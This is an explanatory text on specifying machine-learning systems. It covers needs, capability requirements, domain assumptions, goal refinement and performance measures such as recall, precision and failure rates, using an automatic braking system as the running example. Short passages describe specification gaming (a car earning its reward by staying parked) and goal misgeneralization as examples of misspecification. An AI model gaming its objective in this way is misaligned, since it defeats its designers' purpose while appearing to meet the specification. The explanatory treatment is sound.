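# Specifying what a learned system should achieve: objectives and capability requirements

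## What it means to specify a learned system

In machine learning, engineers supply examples or rewards, and an automatic procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the resulting program does well on them. Before the procedure can run, someone has to decide what the program is for and express that in a form the procedure can use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "specification". It is fairly easy when the program only has to pick out traffic lights in the picture tests that websites use to keep out bots. For many other tasks, people know what they want but cannot express it in precise mathematical language.

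### Programmed and learned behaviour

In ordinary software, a person writes the rules that determine what the program does. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) gives the example of a function that computes tax deductions. Its description names the inputs, requires the income to be positive and points to the part of the tax code that holds the rules. One programmer can write the function from that description, and another can use it without reading the code. The book contrasts this with a function that takes a sound recording and returns the words spoken in it. Its one-line description does not settle which transcripts count as correct or how many errors are too many. Engineers use learning for this task because nobody knows how to write the rules that lead from sound to words. They then ask whether the component works well enough on average, on test data or inside a particular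 product, instead of whether it is correct.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe the standard picture of how a system learns a behaviour. Engineers choose a family of functions f_θ, where θ is the set of adjustable numbers, and a scoring function that measures how well each function does on the training data. The learning procedure then searches for a θ with a good score. Engineers convey the system's purpose only through the data and the scoring function, and these may not determine which θ is learned. Two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, can do equally well on the training data but behave differently on inputs from outside it. Which one the procedure finds depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

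A *specification* therefore has to mean more than a document. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, use the word for nearly everything the designer supplies. For a system that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, that includes the surroundings in which it practises, the reward and the learning algorithm. They cite a result by Orseau and Armstrong showing that the choice of algorithm can change the behaviour a system learns. Suppose a person can interrupt a system during training and override its actions. Q-learning, one standard algorithm, settles on behaviour that ignores the interruptions, while SARSA, a closely related algorithm, does not. A designer who wants the interruptions ignored but picks SARSA has made a specification mistake, even if all the written requirements are correct. From here on, *specification* means everything the designers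 fix to tell the system what to do: data, training objective, tests, written instructions and limits of use. Practitioners seem to hold a similar view. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a survey of software development for such systems, cites an interview study by Vogelsang and Borg which found that requirements for learned systems must cover the training data, the data that arrives in use and the behaviour of the model.

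Complete formal specifications are rare in ordinary software too, as Kästner points out, and engineers routinely work from vague text. Where the text is vague, a programmer decides what the software should do, and a colleague can later read that decision in the code. In a learned system, the behavior in those cases depends on the data and chance, and often nobody notices until the system is in use.

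### From a wish to a formula

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, study an automatic braking system with two parts. A pedestrian detector trained on data reports the pedestrians in camera images, each with a confidence level. A conventionally programmed brake controller applies the brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set distance. The system's goal, "do not hit pedestrians", changes form several times before it is built into the detector. The sample sentences and figures below are invented for illustration.

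The wish starts as a *need*, meaning what the people concerned want to be true in the world once the system is in use:

> No car fitted with this system hits a pedestrian.

The sentence is about cars and people, and nothing in it could serve as an instruction to a machine. A *capability requirement* turns it into a statement of what the system must be able to do, in which conditions and for what purpose, and leaves open how the system achieves this and often how anyone will score it:

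> In town traffic, day or night, in dry weather or rain, the car stops before hitting any person in its way, whatever their age and whether they are walking or in a wheelchair.

The sentence already limits the system's scope by excluding motorways and snow. It does not mention a camera, so a radar would also be acceptable. Engineers derive requirements for the detector and the controller from such a sentence by goal refinement, which means splitting a broad goal into narrower ones step by step.

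A *performance target* is a named measure with a fixed value to be reached on a named set of cases:

> On the 10,000 pictures of test set A, the detector finds at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians within 40 metres.

The main strength of this test is that two people who run it will get the same answer. But it is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the need. It covers only the detector, so a car with bad brakes can pass. A detector that misses every wheelchair user can also pass if wheelchair users make up less than 1% of the pedestrians in the test set and the detector finds everyone else.

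Last comes the *training objective*, the quantity that the learning procedure raises or lowers, such as a loss or a reward. For a simplified detector that only has to say whether a picture contains a pedestrian, a common choice is the cross-entropy loss:

> L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p_θ(xᵢ)) ]

Here xᵢ is one of N training pictures, yᵢ is 1 if a human labeller marked a pedestrian in it and 0 if not, and p_θ(xᵢ) is the detector's probability that it contains a pedestrian. A picture with a pedestrian adds about 0.11 to the sum if the detector gives a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training lowers the average. The formula has no term for distance, speed, age or injury, so missing a child adds as much to the sum as an equally confident false alarm over a lamp post, although parents and insurers would not treat the two errors as equal.

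Each of these steps is reasonable, but each loses something. If too much is lost, or something important is, the result is *misspecification*, where the specification describes something other than what is needed.

### What has to be true of the road

Even a faultless detector and controller do not by themselves keep anyone safe. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a compact way of showing why. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published it in 1997, in a paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It has three ingredients. R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world, and so the need in written form. S is the specification of the machine. D stands for the *domain assumptions*, what the designers take to be true of the surroundings in which the system will work. The work is sound when

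> D, S ⊨ R

that is, when R holds in every situation in which D and S both hold. By Zave's own account, the framework makes it possible to say exactly when the work on requirements is finished.

D is needed because a machine has no direct access to most of what people care about. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, illustrates this with a locked building that only authorised people should be able to enter. A computer cannot detect whether someone is authorised, so it checks a typed password instead. This meets the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That assumption may hold well enough in an office but fail in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. The same software would then fail to meet the requirement, even though it works exactly as specified.

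For the braking system, again with invented figures, the three parts might read as follows.

| | On the braking system |
|---|---|
| R | The car does not hit a person on the crossing. |
| S | When the camera picture shows a person in the car's way 30 metres ahead, the detector reports this and the controller brakes fully at once until the car stands still. |
| D | Anyone in the car's way is in plain view by the time the car is 30 metres off. The car travels at 50 km/h at most, and full braking from that speed stops it in less than 30 metres. |

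If D and S hold, so does R. Full braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 49 metres on ice, with a coefficient of 0.2. On ice, the detector reports the person and the controller brakes at once, but the car slides through the crossing. S is met but R fails, because the last part of D was false. Thick fog leads to the same result for a different reason. The picture shows no person, so S does not require braking.

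The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904 had this structure, although no learning was involved. *Requirements and Risks*, a set of lecture slides by Kang at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simplified account. The requirement was that reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, should be available if and only if the aircraft is on the ground. The software made it available if and only if the wheels were turning, on the assumption that the two conditions always coincide. On a wet runway the wheels did not turn, so the software overrode the pilot when he tried to engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end. More testing of the software against its specification would not have exposed the fault.

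The relation also helps to locate a fault. Bennaceur and colleagues ran their braking system through simulated crossings, varying the pedestrian's size, clothing and walking direction, as well as the weather. The car failed to brake properly in some crossings with children (who look small in the picture), with people walking from left to right, or with bad weather. Any reasonable reading of D includes a child in clear daylight, so the detector is at fault in that case. They read extreme fog as a sign that nobody had drawn the limits of D carefully enough. They do not claim to have found every failure, since their search covers only the conditions they thought to describe.

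Learning makes it harder to show that R holds, for two reasons. First, D must now include the assumption that the road resembles the training data. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* that a detector trained on pictures from sunny days may respond badly to rain. Its training and test data may also include no wheelchair users. Second, learning weakens S, which for Zave and Jackson describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world. Easterbrook separates whether S and D together secure R from whether the program satisfies S. Hand-written code can in principle be proved to satisfy S, but testing a trained detector gives a failure rate. If the detector misses some of the people in front of it, S and D cannot guarantee that the car never hits anyone. Either R has to allow a tolerable rate of collisions, or something other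 than the detector, such as a second sensor or a lower speed limit, has to compensate for the misses.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

AI safety researchers use different terms for much the same problem. In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of the AI company DeepMind distinguished the *ideal specification*, the *design specification* and the *revealed specification*. A summary of their post in Analytics India Magazine describes these as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. The revealed specification is the one an observer would write down after watching the system.

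Suppose the designers' ideal is a braking system that stops for everybody. Their design is a detector trained on a summer's worth of labelled pictures, with the loss and target given above. On the road, the car stops only for upright adults in daylight. The designers never wrote this down, but it describes the system better than any document they have.

Kenton and colleagues describe misspecification as a gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. This gap can lead to *specification gaming*, in which the system satisfies its specification as written but defeats the purpose. For example, a car trained with a reward for each hour without a collision could earn the full reward by staying parked.

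The behaviour can also depart from the ideal even when the design contains no error. *Underspecification* means that systems that behave differently in use, like θ₁ and θ₂ above, meet the specification equally well. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system trained on a correct objective competently pursues a different goal in new conditions. For example, if every pedestrian in the training pictures was on a striped crossing, and no picture without a pedestrian had stripes, the car might learn to stop smoothly for stripes and drive on towards a person standing where there are none.

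Kenton and colleagues define misspecification more broadly. Besides faults in the data and in the training process, they include a failure to say what should happen in unfamiliar conditions, and they discuss underspecification under that heading. This has some merit, since the designers could have supplied more varied data. But designers could always have supplied more, so almost any failure would count as misspecification. The narrower usage distinguishes faults in what the designers asked for from faults in what the system learned.

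Alexander (2018) pointed out in *AI and safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that the discrepancy between ideal and revealed specification is not restricted to machine learning, or even to software, and that learning only provides new ways to produce it. Ortega and Maini's terms have no separate place for D. On the icy road, for example, the design and the behaviour agree perfectly, and the ice causes the problem.

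### The senses of "capability"

The word "capability" has at least four uses in this field, and a detector can have a capability in one sense but lack it in another. For example, a detector might miss people in wheelchairs today but would find them after brief extra training on a few hundred pictures.

By Shah and colleagues' provisional definition, this detector is capable of the task. They call a model capable of a task in a setting if engineers can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning can mean rewording the model's instructions or training it further on a little data. Capability in this sense is a property of the model, and a model may have it well before people discover it.

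Yang and colleagues use "capability" to mean a fine-grained specification of behaviour that people expect of a model. Their list for a pedestrian detector includes recognising pedestrians in wheelchairs, coping with extreme weather and detecting people of all ages. These remain requirements even if a given detector fails to meet them. They contrast this kind of specification with one in ordinary software, where a single wrong output is a bug. A learned model will make occasional mistakes, so they measure its failure rate for each capability and look for capabilities where it fails systematically.

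*CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a proposal for training language models against written rules, defines capability more strictly, as the reliable satisfaction of explicit requirements that depend on context. The untuned detector lacks the capability by this standard. Ball contrasts capability with intelligence, the ability to solve open-ended problems under loosely stated goals. A model may do well in a mathematics competition and still recommend drugs that are not on a hospital's approved list. Ball argues that most such requirements become matters of fact once the context is fixed, and reports a small study in support. Five annotators judged 500 outputs. They agreed only moderately on whether an output was good medical advice (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was higher, at 0.73, when they were asked whether the output recommended only approved drugs and flagged the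 reasons against using them. It was 0.98 in a third condition, in which they ran a coded rule and reported its verdict, but that figure is weak evidence because a program returns the same verdict to everyone who runs it.

In procurement, a capability is an ability that a buyer needs. A city ordering buses might ask for vehicles that stop for pedestrians on its routes after dark, and let the bidders choose the sensors and software. Yang and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a government department contracts an outside team to build a model for satellite images. The department cannot share its classified pictures, so the team works from public ones, and the delivered model fails in use. A list of the required capabilities, each illustrated with public pictures, would have let the department describe those failures without showing the classified ones.

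From here on, "capability requirement" has the buyer's meaning, with conditions as detailed as those Yang and colleagues give. "Capability" alone means what a model can do, as it does for Shah and colleagues. A capability requirement can therefore be clear even if no existing model can meet it.

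## Stating the need as capability requirements

"No car fitted with this system hits a pedestrian" expresses a need, but nobody could build a system from it. Requirements engineers have a fairly settled routine for turning such a sentence into requirements. They find out whom the system will affect, ask what it is for, split that purpose into smaller goals, make a component or a person responsible for each goal, and write down their assumptions about the world. For a learned component, they also need to list the capabilities it must have. In practice they move back and forth between these steps, because a late discovery, such as one about fog or wheelchairs, can change an earlier answer.

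### People and purpose

A manufacturer orders the braking system and a driver pays for it, but the pedestrians it protects have no say in either decision. The first step is to list everyone else with a stake in the system. The list would include pedestrians of all ages, wheelchair users, passengers, the authorities that approve cars for sale, and drivers following behind, who may run into a car that brakes for no reason.

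Other people belong on the list for their expertise. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, recommend consulting data scientists and legal experts from the start, while also looking for further sources of data. They also want engineers to find out early which personal characteristics, such as race or gender, the system must not use to distinguish between people. A closely related question for a pedestrian detector is which people it might detect less reliably than others.

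The next step is to ask why until the purpose appears. Suppose the manufacturer first asks for a camera that recognises pedestrians at 40 metres. The controller needs this to brake in time and avoid hitting anyone. Avoiding collisions matters, in turn, because it lets people cross the road safely. The questions can stop there, because the next answer would be public health or the freedom to move about a city, which no braking system can secure. Safe crossing already requires more than avoiding collisions, because a car that always stops an arm's length from people's knees hits nobody but would frighten many of them off the crossing.

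### Refining the purpose with KAOS

KAOS is a goal modelling method in which engineers draw a system's purposes as a diagram, with the broadest goal at the top and narrower goals below. The goals above a given goal explain why it is needed, and the goals below it explain how it is achieved. In Bennaceur and colleagues' diagram of the braking system, the top goal is Achieve[SafePedestrianCrossing]. It depends on two narrower goals, Always[DetectPedestrianCrossing] and a rule that the car always brakes if there is a pedestrian crossing. A domain property, PedestrianCrossingVisible, describes the world and requires no action. The diagram also contains SmoothBraking, a *soft goal*, or quality that engineers try to improve as far as other goals allow.

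A refinement is complete if the sub-goals and the domain properties together guarantee the goal above them:

> Detect, Brake, Visible ⊨ SafeCrossing

This has the same form as Zave and Jackson's D, S ⊨ R. To check it, engineers look for a situation in which everything on the left-hand side is true but the right-hand side is false. Ice creates such a situation, so the left-hand side also needs a domain property about grip.

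Goal names also need to be clear. "DetectPedestrianCrossing" could mean detecting a person who is crossing or detecting the crossing itself, and a team that read it the second way might collect thousands of pictures of painted road markings. A later diagram by Bennaceur and colleagues uses the clearer Always[DetectPedestrian].

Engineers can stop refining a goal when a single component or person could achieve it. Bennaceur and colleagues assign detection to the perception component and braking to the brake controller. A real car would also need people to keep the lens clean and service the brakes. Assigning a goal to people only makes sense if they can and will meet it. Pedestrians shouldn't be made responsible for wearing something bright, for example, because some of them are young children who can't be held to that.

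### Assumptions and capabilities

Once every goal has an owner, the engineers write down the domain assumptions with checkable limits. In their simulator, Bennaceur and colleagues treat fog at a setting of 50 per cent as an ordinary driving condition, so failing to detect a child in such fog counts as a failure. They put extreme fog outside the conditions in which the system should work. Somebody has to decide where ordinary fog ends and extreme fog begins, preferably before seeing the test results, because afterwards it is easy to draw the line just where the detector begins to fail.

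The assumptions also have to cover the data. One data scientist told Vogelsang and Borg about cases where an organisation had trained models on data it also used to monitor the staff who reported it. The staff had entered what the incentive system rewarded, so the data did not describe reality. As a result, the models seemed to do well during development but were useless in service.

The last step is to list the capabilities the learned part needs. Engineers take the goal they assigned to it and ask in which permitted conditions it might fail. Yang and colleagues mention domain knowledge, analysis of past errors and searches of existing texts as ways to find candidates, and note that most of these take a lot of expert work. Their examples come from different lines of thought. Wheelchair users are a rare but important case, bad weather is a change that anyone can foresee, and age is a variation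 within the concept of a pedestrian.

Simulated trials can add to the list. In 25 baseline runs by Bennaceur and colleagues, the system was unreliable at detecting both adults and children. When they kept the weather and clothing constant, it detected adults fairly well but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to brake. It also failed with an adult at short distance, which they suspect was related to a cluttered background. In at least one run, the car braked late for an adult wearing bright clothing, which road safety campaigns recommend.

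The procedure might produce a list like the one below, whose wording and figures are only illustrative. "Detector" means the learned component that does the recognising, whether or not it uses a camera. The list assumes town streets, speeds of up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, a clean lens and working brakes.

1. The detector recognises children of every age, whether they are standing, walking or running, early enough for the car to stop, because small children are the least able to judge traffic.
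2. It recognises people in wheelchairs as early as it recognises people on foot, so that they can use the same crossings.
3. It recognises people in dark or bright clothes and against busy backgrounds such as shop fronts, since nobody dresses for a detector.
4. In fog in which a driver can see 50 metres, it recognises people early enough for the car to stop. In thicker fog it reports that it cannot see well enough, so that the car can slow down or warn the driver.
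5. When a person steps out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead, it recognises them quickly enough for a car travelling at 30 km/h to stop. At higher speeds it does so quickly enough to make the impact as slow as the brakes allow.
6. When nobody is in the car's way or about to step into it, the detector does not report anyone there, even beside lamp posts, posters of people and bus queues, so that needless braking does not hurt passengers or the people in the car behind.

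The fifth requirement has two parts because braking distance depends on speed. Full braking from 30 km/h on dry asphalt takes about 5 metres, which leaves the system roughly 0.6 seconds to react. From 50 km/h the 10 metres are not enough, and the car would hit the person at about 27 km/h even if it reacted instantly, so no detector could prevent the collision. If the need is that no car hits anyone, the car also has to drive more slowly past parked cars, and it is useful to know this before collecting any pictures.

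### Reading a capability as a failure rate

These sentences look like ordinary software requirements, but engineers have to judge them differently. If the brake controller once ignores a report of a person within the set distance, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A detector that misses one child in one picture has no such line, which is why Yang and colleagues go by failure rates. They call a capability a *soft lower bound*: it sets a minimum for the model's behaviour, but isolated mistakes do not count as a breach. In symbols, the classical requirement is

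> for every permitted input x, the output is correct

and the capability requirement for a capability c is

> F(c) = failures on cases of c ÷ all cases of c, with F(c) ≤ ε(c)

where ε(c) is the failure rate that people are prepared to tolerate for that capability.

For the first requirement on the list, it makes more sense to count each encounter with a child as a "case" than each picture. Suppose a detector has a 10 per cent miss rate when every picture of a child is counted separately. If it misses each child in one picture out of ten, the car will probably still stop, because the next picture arrives a fraction of a second later. If it instead misses one child out of ten in every picture of that child, the car runs that child over. This second pattern is a real danger because whatever makes a child hard to see, such as a small body or fog, is usually still there in the next picture.

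A failure rate also has to be estimated from enough cases. Bennaceur and colleagues ran their fog trial five times with each type of pedestrian, and the detector consistently missed the children. Five runs are enough to reveal a problem of that size, but they would not be enough to show that the detector is reliable, since a system that fails 45 per cent of the time still passes five independent runs about once in twenty attempts.

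### Granularity and conflict

The requirements on the list can be too coarse or too fine. "Recognises pedestrians" is too coarse, because an average over all pedestrians can hide failures on wheelchair users. "Recognises a child in a yellow raincoat coming from the left in drizzle" is too fine, since few people would care about that case separately and nobody would have enough pictures of it. Splitting by every condition at once soon produces too many cases to handle, as six conditions with four values each give 4,096 combinations.

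Yang and colleagues point out that capabilities often form a hierarchy, from broad ones that engineers can reuse elsewhere to narrow ones that fit a single setting. In product reviews, for example, "cold" is praise for a refrigerator but less so for a thermos. They had trouble with how broad a capability should be in a small experiment with models that judge whether reviews are favourable. They used keywords to select reviews representing each capability. The words "not" and "n't" selected 51.6 per cent of the data, which was too similar to the whole to be informative. Phrases such as "should have" selected 3.6 per cent, and this more distinctive group was more useful for predicting how well the models would handle other kinds of product.

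They leave the right level of detail open. A sensible rule is to split a capability when there is reason to expect different failure rates, or when the failures would hurt different people. By that rule, children and wheelchair users each need an entry, but left-handed pedestrians do not. Pedestrians crossing from left to right might need one too after the simulated trials, although nobody would have thought of it beforehand.

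A longer list also reveals more conflicts between requirements. The first version of the braking system built by Bennaceur and colleagues missed children and braked needlessly. After they changed the detector and the confidence it needed before braking, the system missed fewer children but braked needlessly more often. The first and sixth requirements above conflict in this way.

Their diagram makes the choice between false alarms and misses look easier than it is, because it shows needless braking interfering only with the soft goal of a smooth ride, which clearly matters less than a child's life. A hard stop can also injure people, by throwing a bus passenger to the floor or causing a collision from behind. Vogelsang and Borg say that the requirements engineer should find out whether false alarms and misses are equally bad. The answer should come from the people who bear the consequences,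 or someone who can answer for them, and it should be in writing. Otherwise the engineer who sets the confidence threshold will make the decision alone, perhaps without realizing it.

Agreement is harder when people use different vocabularies. Yang and colleagues note that an expert may ask for a model that is "invariant to environmental conditions", while a lay person would ask for one that works the same in sun, rain and storms. They hope that lists of capabilities can give both a common language, but they have no tested method for settling disputes. Bennaceur and colleagues don't have one either, and they chose the goals and compromises themselves without involving stakeholders.

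### What is known of practice

Vogelsang and Borg were among the first to ask practitioners about this. They interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each, two from research and two from industry, where one worked on cars and the other on credit. One said that customers did not understand the performance measures, so he often preferred to give them the "lift", which compares a model with random choice. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15 per cent of a population and 60 per cent of the people a model selects, the lift is 4. He also described a legal problem. He might know that he needed about 20 of 100 features in the data, but not which 20, so he had to ask for consent to use them all, and the legal department would later object to the 80 he had collected and not used. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making many decisions that required knowledge of the customer's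 business, and that requirements engineers should take part in them. The conclusion is well argued but tentative, since it rests on four interviews, and they present the study as a first step.

*A Catalogue of Concerns for Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), by Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes, is a checklist of 45 concerns to consider when specifying a system with a learned component. They drew the concerns from a literature review, their own industrial projects and a practitioner's book, and grouped them into five perspectives. The examples in the last column apply these concerns to the braking system.

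| Perspective | Concerns | One of them, for the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 7 | Customer expectations: how often drivers expect it to be wrong |
| User experience | 7 | Forcefulness: whether it brakes by itself or only warns the driver |
| Infrastructure | 8 | Execution engine: whether the detector runs in the car or on a remote computer |
| Model | 10 | Inference time: how long the detector may take over one picture |
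| Data | 13 | Completeness: whether the pictures cover every situation on the road |

The catalogue helps people avoid forgetting things, and nearly half of it concerns things other than the model or the data. The evidence for it is thin. Villamizar and colleagues presented it to eight practitioners in a 20-minute talk and then discussed it with them for 45 minutes. The participants had not known about many of the concerns and found them relevant. One data scientist asked to add a baseline dataset. Villamizar and colleagues describe the group as very experienced, but five of the eight had worked in the field for two years or less. Two of the catalogue's creators also moderated the session, which may have discouraged criticism.

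In a follow-up, *Towards Perspective-Based Specification of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Villamizar, Kalinowski and Lopes (2022) suggested whom to consult on each concern: business owners, designers, software engineers or data scientists. They also added a template in which an "E" marks requirements that a team can only settle by experiment, such as how accurate the model can be. The mark is useful because a team that has to fill in every box on the first day will make up numbers. Practitioners helped fill in the template for two industrial projects, but only in retrospect.

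By late 2025, researchers had made many such proposals but run few trials. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine Learning-Based Software Systems*, Breda, Valle and colleagues searched five databases that December, got 519 results and kept 23 studies, the oldest from 2019. Only five involved collaboration between universities and industry. Researchers had most often extended goal-oriented methods, usually with i*, a modelling language related to KAOS. The catalogue had meanwhile grown to 60 concerns.

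For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about perception systems for cars between March and June 2025. They found that written requirements fall behind what the systems do. A team retrains the model or changes a sensor, and the document still describes the old behaviour. New abilities also bring expectations that nobody writes down. When a system that used to detect pedestrians starts to predict where they will walk, people assume it predicts far enough ahead and reacts fast enough, but there may be no requirement for either and so no test.

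The question takes a different form for language-model applications because people can change what such a system does by rewriting its instructions. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, argue that as AI agents make code easier to write, engineers will spend more of their effort on expressing and checking requirements. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners who build agents, which here means systems that combine a language model with tools to act for a user. The teams roughly outlined the need, built the agent, watched what it did and then revised their requirements. These requirements changed from fixed descriptions into criteria for judging behaviour, which makes them similar to capability requirements.

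That finding seems to count against starting with a list of requirements. Cannavale and colleagues also consider agents a new engineering problem that older goal-oriented methods such as KAOS were not designed for, because those methods assume that engineers write the agent's reasoning by hand. But a team can only learn requirements from a system's mistakes in use if those mistakes do little harm, as when colleagues try out an office assistant. Mistakes by a braking system can injure people, so the team building it needs a first list of requirements and a simulator to find out what the list left out.

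Some teams ask people what they need before building a system. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study of a chatbot for a company's personnel department. The researchers interviewed six employees about trust and their needs, then refined the results with five AI experts in a two-day workshop. They wrote explicit requirements, linked them to design decisions and tested a prototype with made-up personnel data. The survey still concludes that finding stakeholders, learning their needs and reaching agreement all need more study. Samples of this size are common. For example, *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) draws on interviews with five practitioners about how teams discover and fix failures in language-model applications.

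Interviews can show that a problem exists and why people work as they do, but they are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Cannavale and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, referrals and a LinkedIn post, and 22 of their 36 participants worked in Europe. The last 11 interviews added nothing new to their categories, so the description is probably fairly complete for people like these. Six participants read the resulting theory and recognised their own work in it, but this does not show whether teams that work this way build better agents.

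Small case studies, by contrast, can show that engineers are able to carry a method through from goal to test. The braking example of Bennaceur and colleagues does this, but only for one simplified system and without a rival method for comparison. Finding out whether capability requirements prevent failures would require giving the same brief to similar teams, some with the procedure and some without, and comparing what they deliver. None of the studies described here does this. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise says the evidence is too scarce for practitioners to judge whether the proposed approaches are feasible.

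### Signs of a badly stated need

Some faults in a requirement can be found just by reading it. A common one is naming a solution instead of the need behind it. Asking why "The car shall have a lidar" (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) is required soon leads to the need to detect people in the dark, which other sensors might meet as well or more cheaply. "The detector shall reach 99 per cent on test set A" has the same fault if nobody can say what the 99 per cent is for. A named solution can still be a real constraint. The credit specialist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed had to use at least five years of data for models of loan losses, whatever his own judgement, because the rules of his profession required it. The requirement should then name the rule, so that people know whom to ask when it changes.

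An unstated setting is harder to notice because each reader fills in their own. "The car stops for pedestrians" may mean a dry street at 30 km/h to the engineer and a country road in November to the buyer. "Passes the safety tests" has the same problem and needs a country and a year. An engineering manager told Saeeda and Abraham that there used to be only Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, but that individual countries had begun to adjust the tests.

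Some requirements use words that sound demanding but exclude nothing, and "robust" is probably the most popular of these. Breda and colleagues cite a complaint in one of their 23 studies that researchers often want a model to be robust to "small changes" without defining a small change. That study proposes measuring the change in the input and setting limits within which the model must still work. For the braking system, "robust to fog" could become "in fog that cuts visibility to 50 metres, the detector recognises the same people within 40 metres as it does in clear air". This still leaves "people" undefined. The same study lists "pedestrian" among the concepts that are hard to specify, and if a team has not discussed who counts as one, its labellers may leave out a man pushing a bicycle or a woman who has fallen over in the road.

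## Setting a measurable performance target

A target might read, "On the 10,000 pictures of test set A, the detector finds at least 99 per cent of the pedestrians within 40 metres." This is more precise than most targets, but two engineers could still disagree about what it requires. They could disagree about whether a team whose detector finds 98.9 per cent may retrain it and try again on the same pictures, or about how sure anyone can be that a detector that finds 99.1 per cent would do as well on the next 10,000. One of the data scientists who spoke to Vogelsang and Borg said that a project needs clear requirements and, above all, a stated evaluation measure, but the measure alone doesn't settle these questions.

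### The parts of a target

A complete target has six parts. The table gives an example of each, with invented figures, for the requirement that the detector recognises children early enough for the car to stop.

| Part | For the braking system |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of encounters in which the detector reports the child too late for the car to stop |
| Value | Below 1 per cent |
| Population of cases | Encounters with children aged 3 to 12, drawn at random from recordings made in ten towns |
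| Conditions | Up to 50 km/h, daylight or street lighting, clean lens, working brakes |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |
| If the system falls short | The manufacturer does not release it, and may retest once, on new encounters, after changing the detector |

The last two are easy to leave out, because a target reads perfectly well without them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives the full targets for an emergency braking system built and tested in a driving simulator. The component that recognises pedestrians must reach 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and make no more than one false report per thousand pictures within 80 metres. These targets apply only when the radar has found an object that the car would reach in under four seconds. The setting is a country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and a top speed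 of 70 km/h.

The limit of one false report per thousand pictures applies only when the radar reports something in the way. The camera takes ten pictures a second, so if the limit covered all driving, it would allow one false report every 100 seconds.

Even here, the specification and the results table set different limits for one target. The specification requires that, in 99 per cent of five-picture sequences, the component miss the pedestrian in no more than one picture. It therefore allows more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3 per cent. In the final test, with a filter for unfamiliar input switched on, the figure was 2.3 per cent, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the specification.

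The "accuracy" figure has a different problem. The makers divided the number of pedestrians found by the number of all pictures, including those with nobody in them, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3 per cent. Without the filter, the system scored 96.1 per cent. Dividing by the number of pedestrians gives 99.9 per cent. Neither error does any harm in a simulator, and the makers forbid anyone to use the system in a real car, but in a contract either error could determine which party has to pay.

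### Recall, precision and false alarms

Three measures cover most of what people want to know about a detector. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 short scenes, 1,000 have a person in the car's way. The detector reports 990 of these people, and also falsely reports a person in 90 of the 9,000 clear scenes.

> recall = people reported ÷ people present = 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99%
>
> precision = correct reports ÷ all reports = 990 ÷ 1,080 = 91.7%
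>
> false-alarm rate = false reports ÷ scenes with nobody in the way = 90 ÷ 9,000 = 1%

The *miss rate* is what recall leaves over, here 1 per cent.

Precision depends on how common pedestrians are as well as on the detector. On a real road, a person might be in the way in only one scene out of 10,000. In a million such scenes, the same detector would report 99 of the 100 people and raise 9,999 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 1 per cent. A precision target therefore has to include the proportion of test scenes that contain pedestrians. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not depend on this proportion, but they do change if the scenes become harder.

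Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is worse still for rare events. On that same road, a detector that never reports anybody is 99.99 per cent accurate. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts no terrorist attack. The guidebook also warns against relying on precision and recall alone, since neither counts the cases where a system correctly reports nothing. It also questions the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, because the score treats the two as equally important and decision makers seldom do.

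Vogelsang and Borg, on the other hand, cite the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng's advice to choose a single number for each project, because that makes progress easier to measure. A team can follow both pieces of advice at different times, using one number to compare this week's detector with last week's and separate limits on misses and false alarms to decide whether the car goes on sale.

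The false-alarm rate is hard to calculate in practice because it requires a count of the occasions when nobody was there. A detector that searches a whole picture correctly reports nothing for every empty patch, but a picture has no natural number of patches. The SMIRK project therefore counted false reports per picture. For a finished car, needless stops per 10,000 kilometres would probably mean more to the people inside.

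### What an average hides

In a hypothetical test set, 98 per cent of the pedestrians are adults and 2 per cent are children. The detector finds 99 per cent of the adults and none of the children.

> 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.9702

Overall detection is 97.02 per cent, so a car that stops for no child at all meets a target of 97 per cent.

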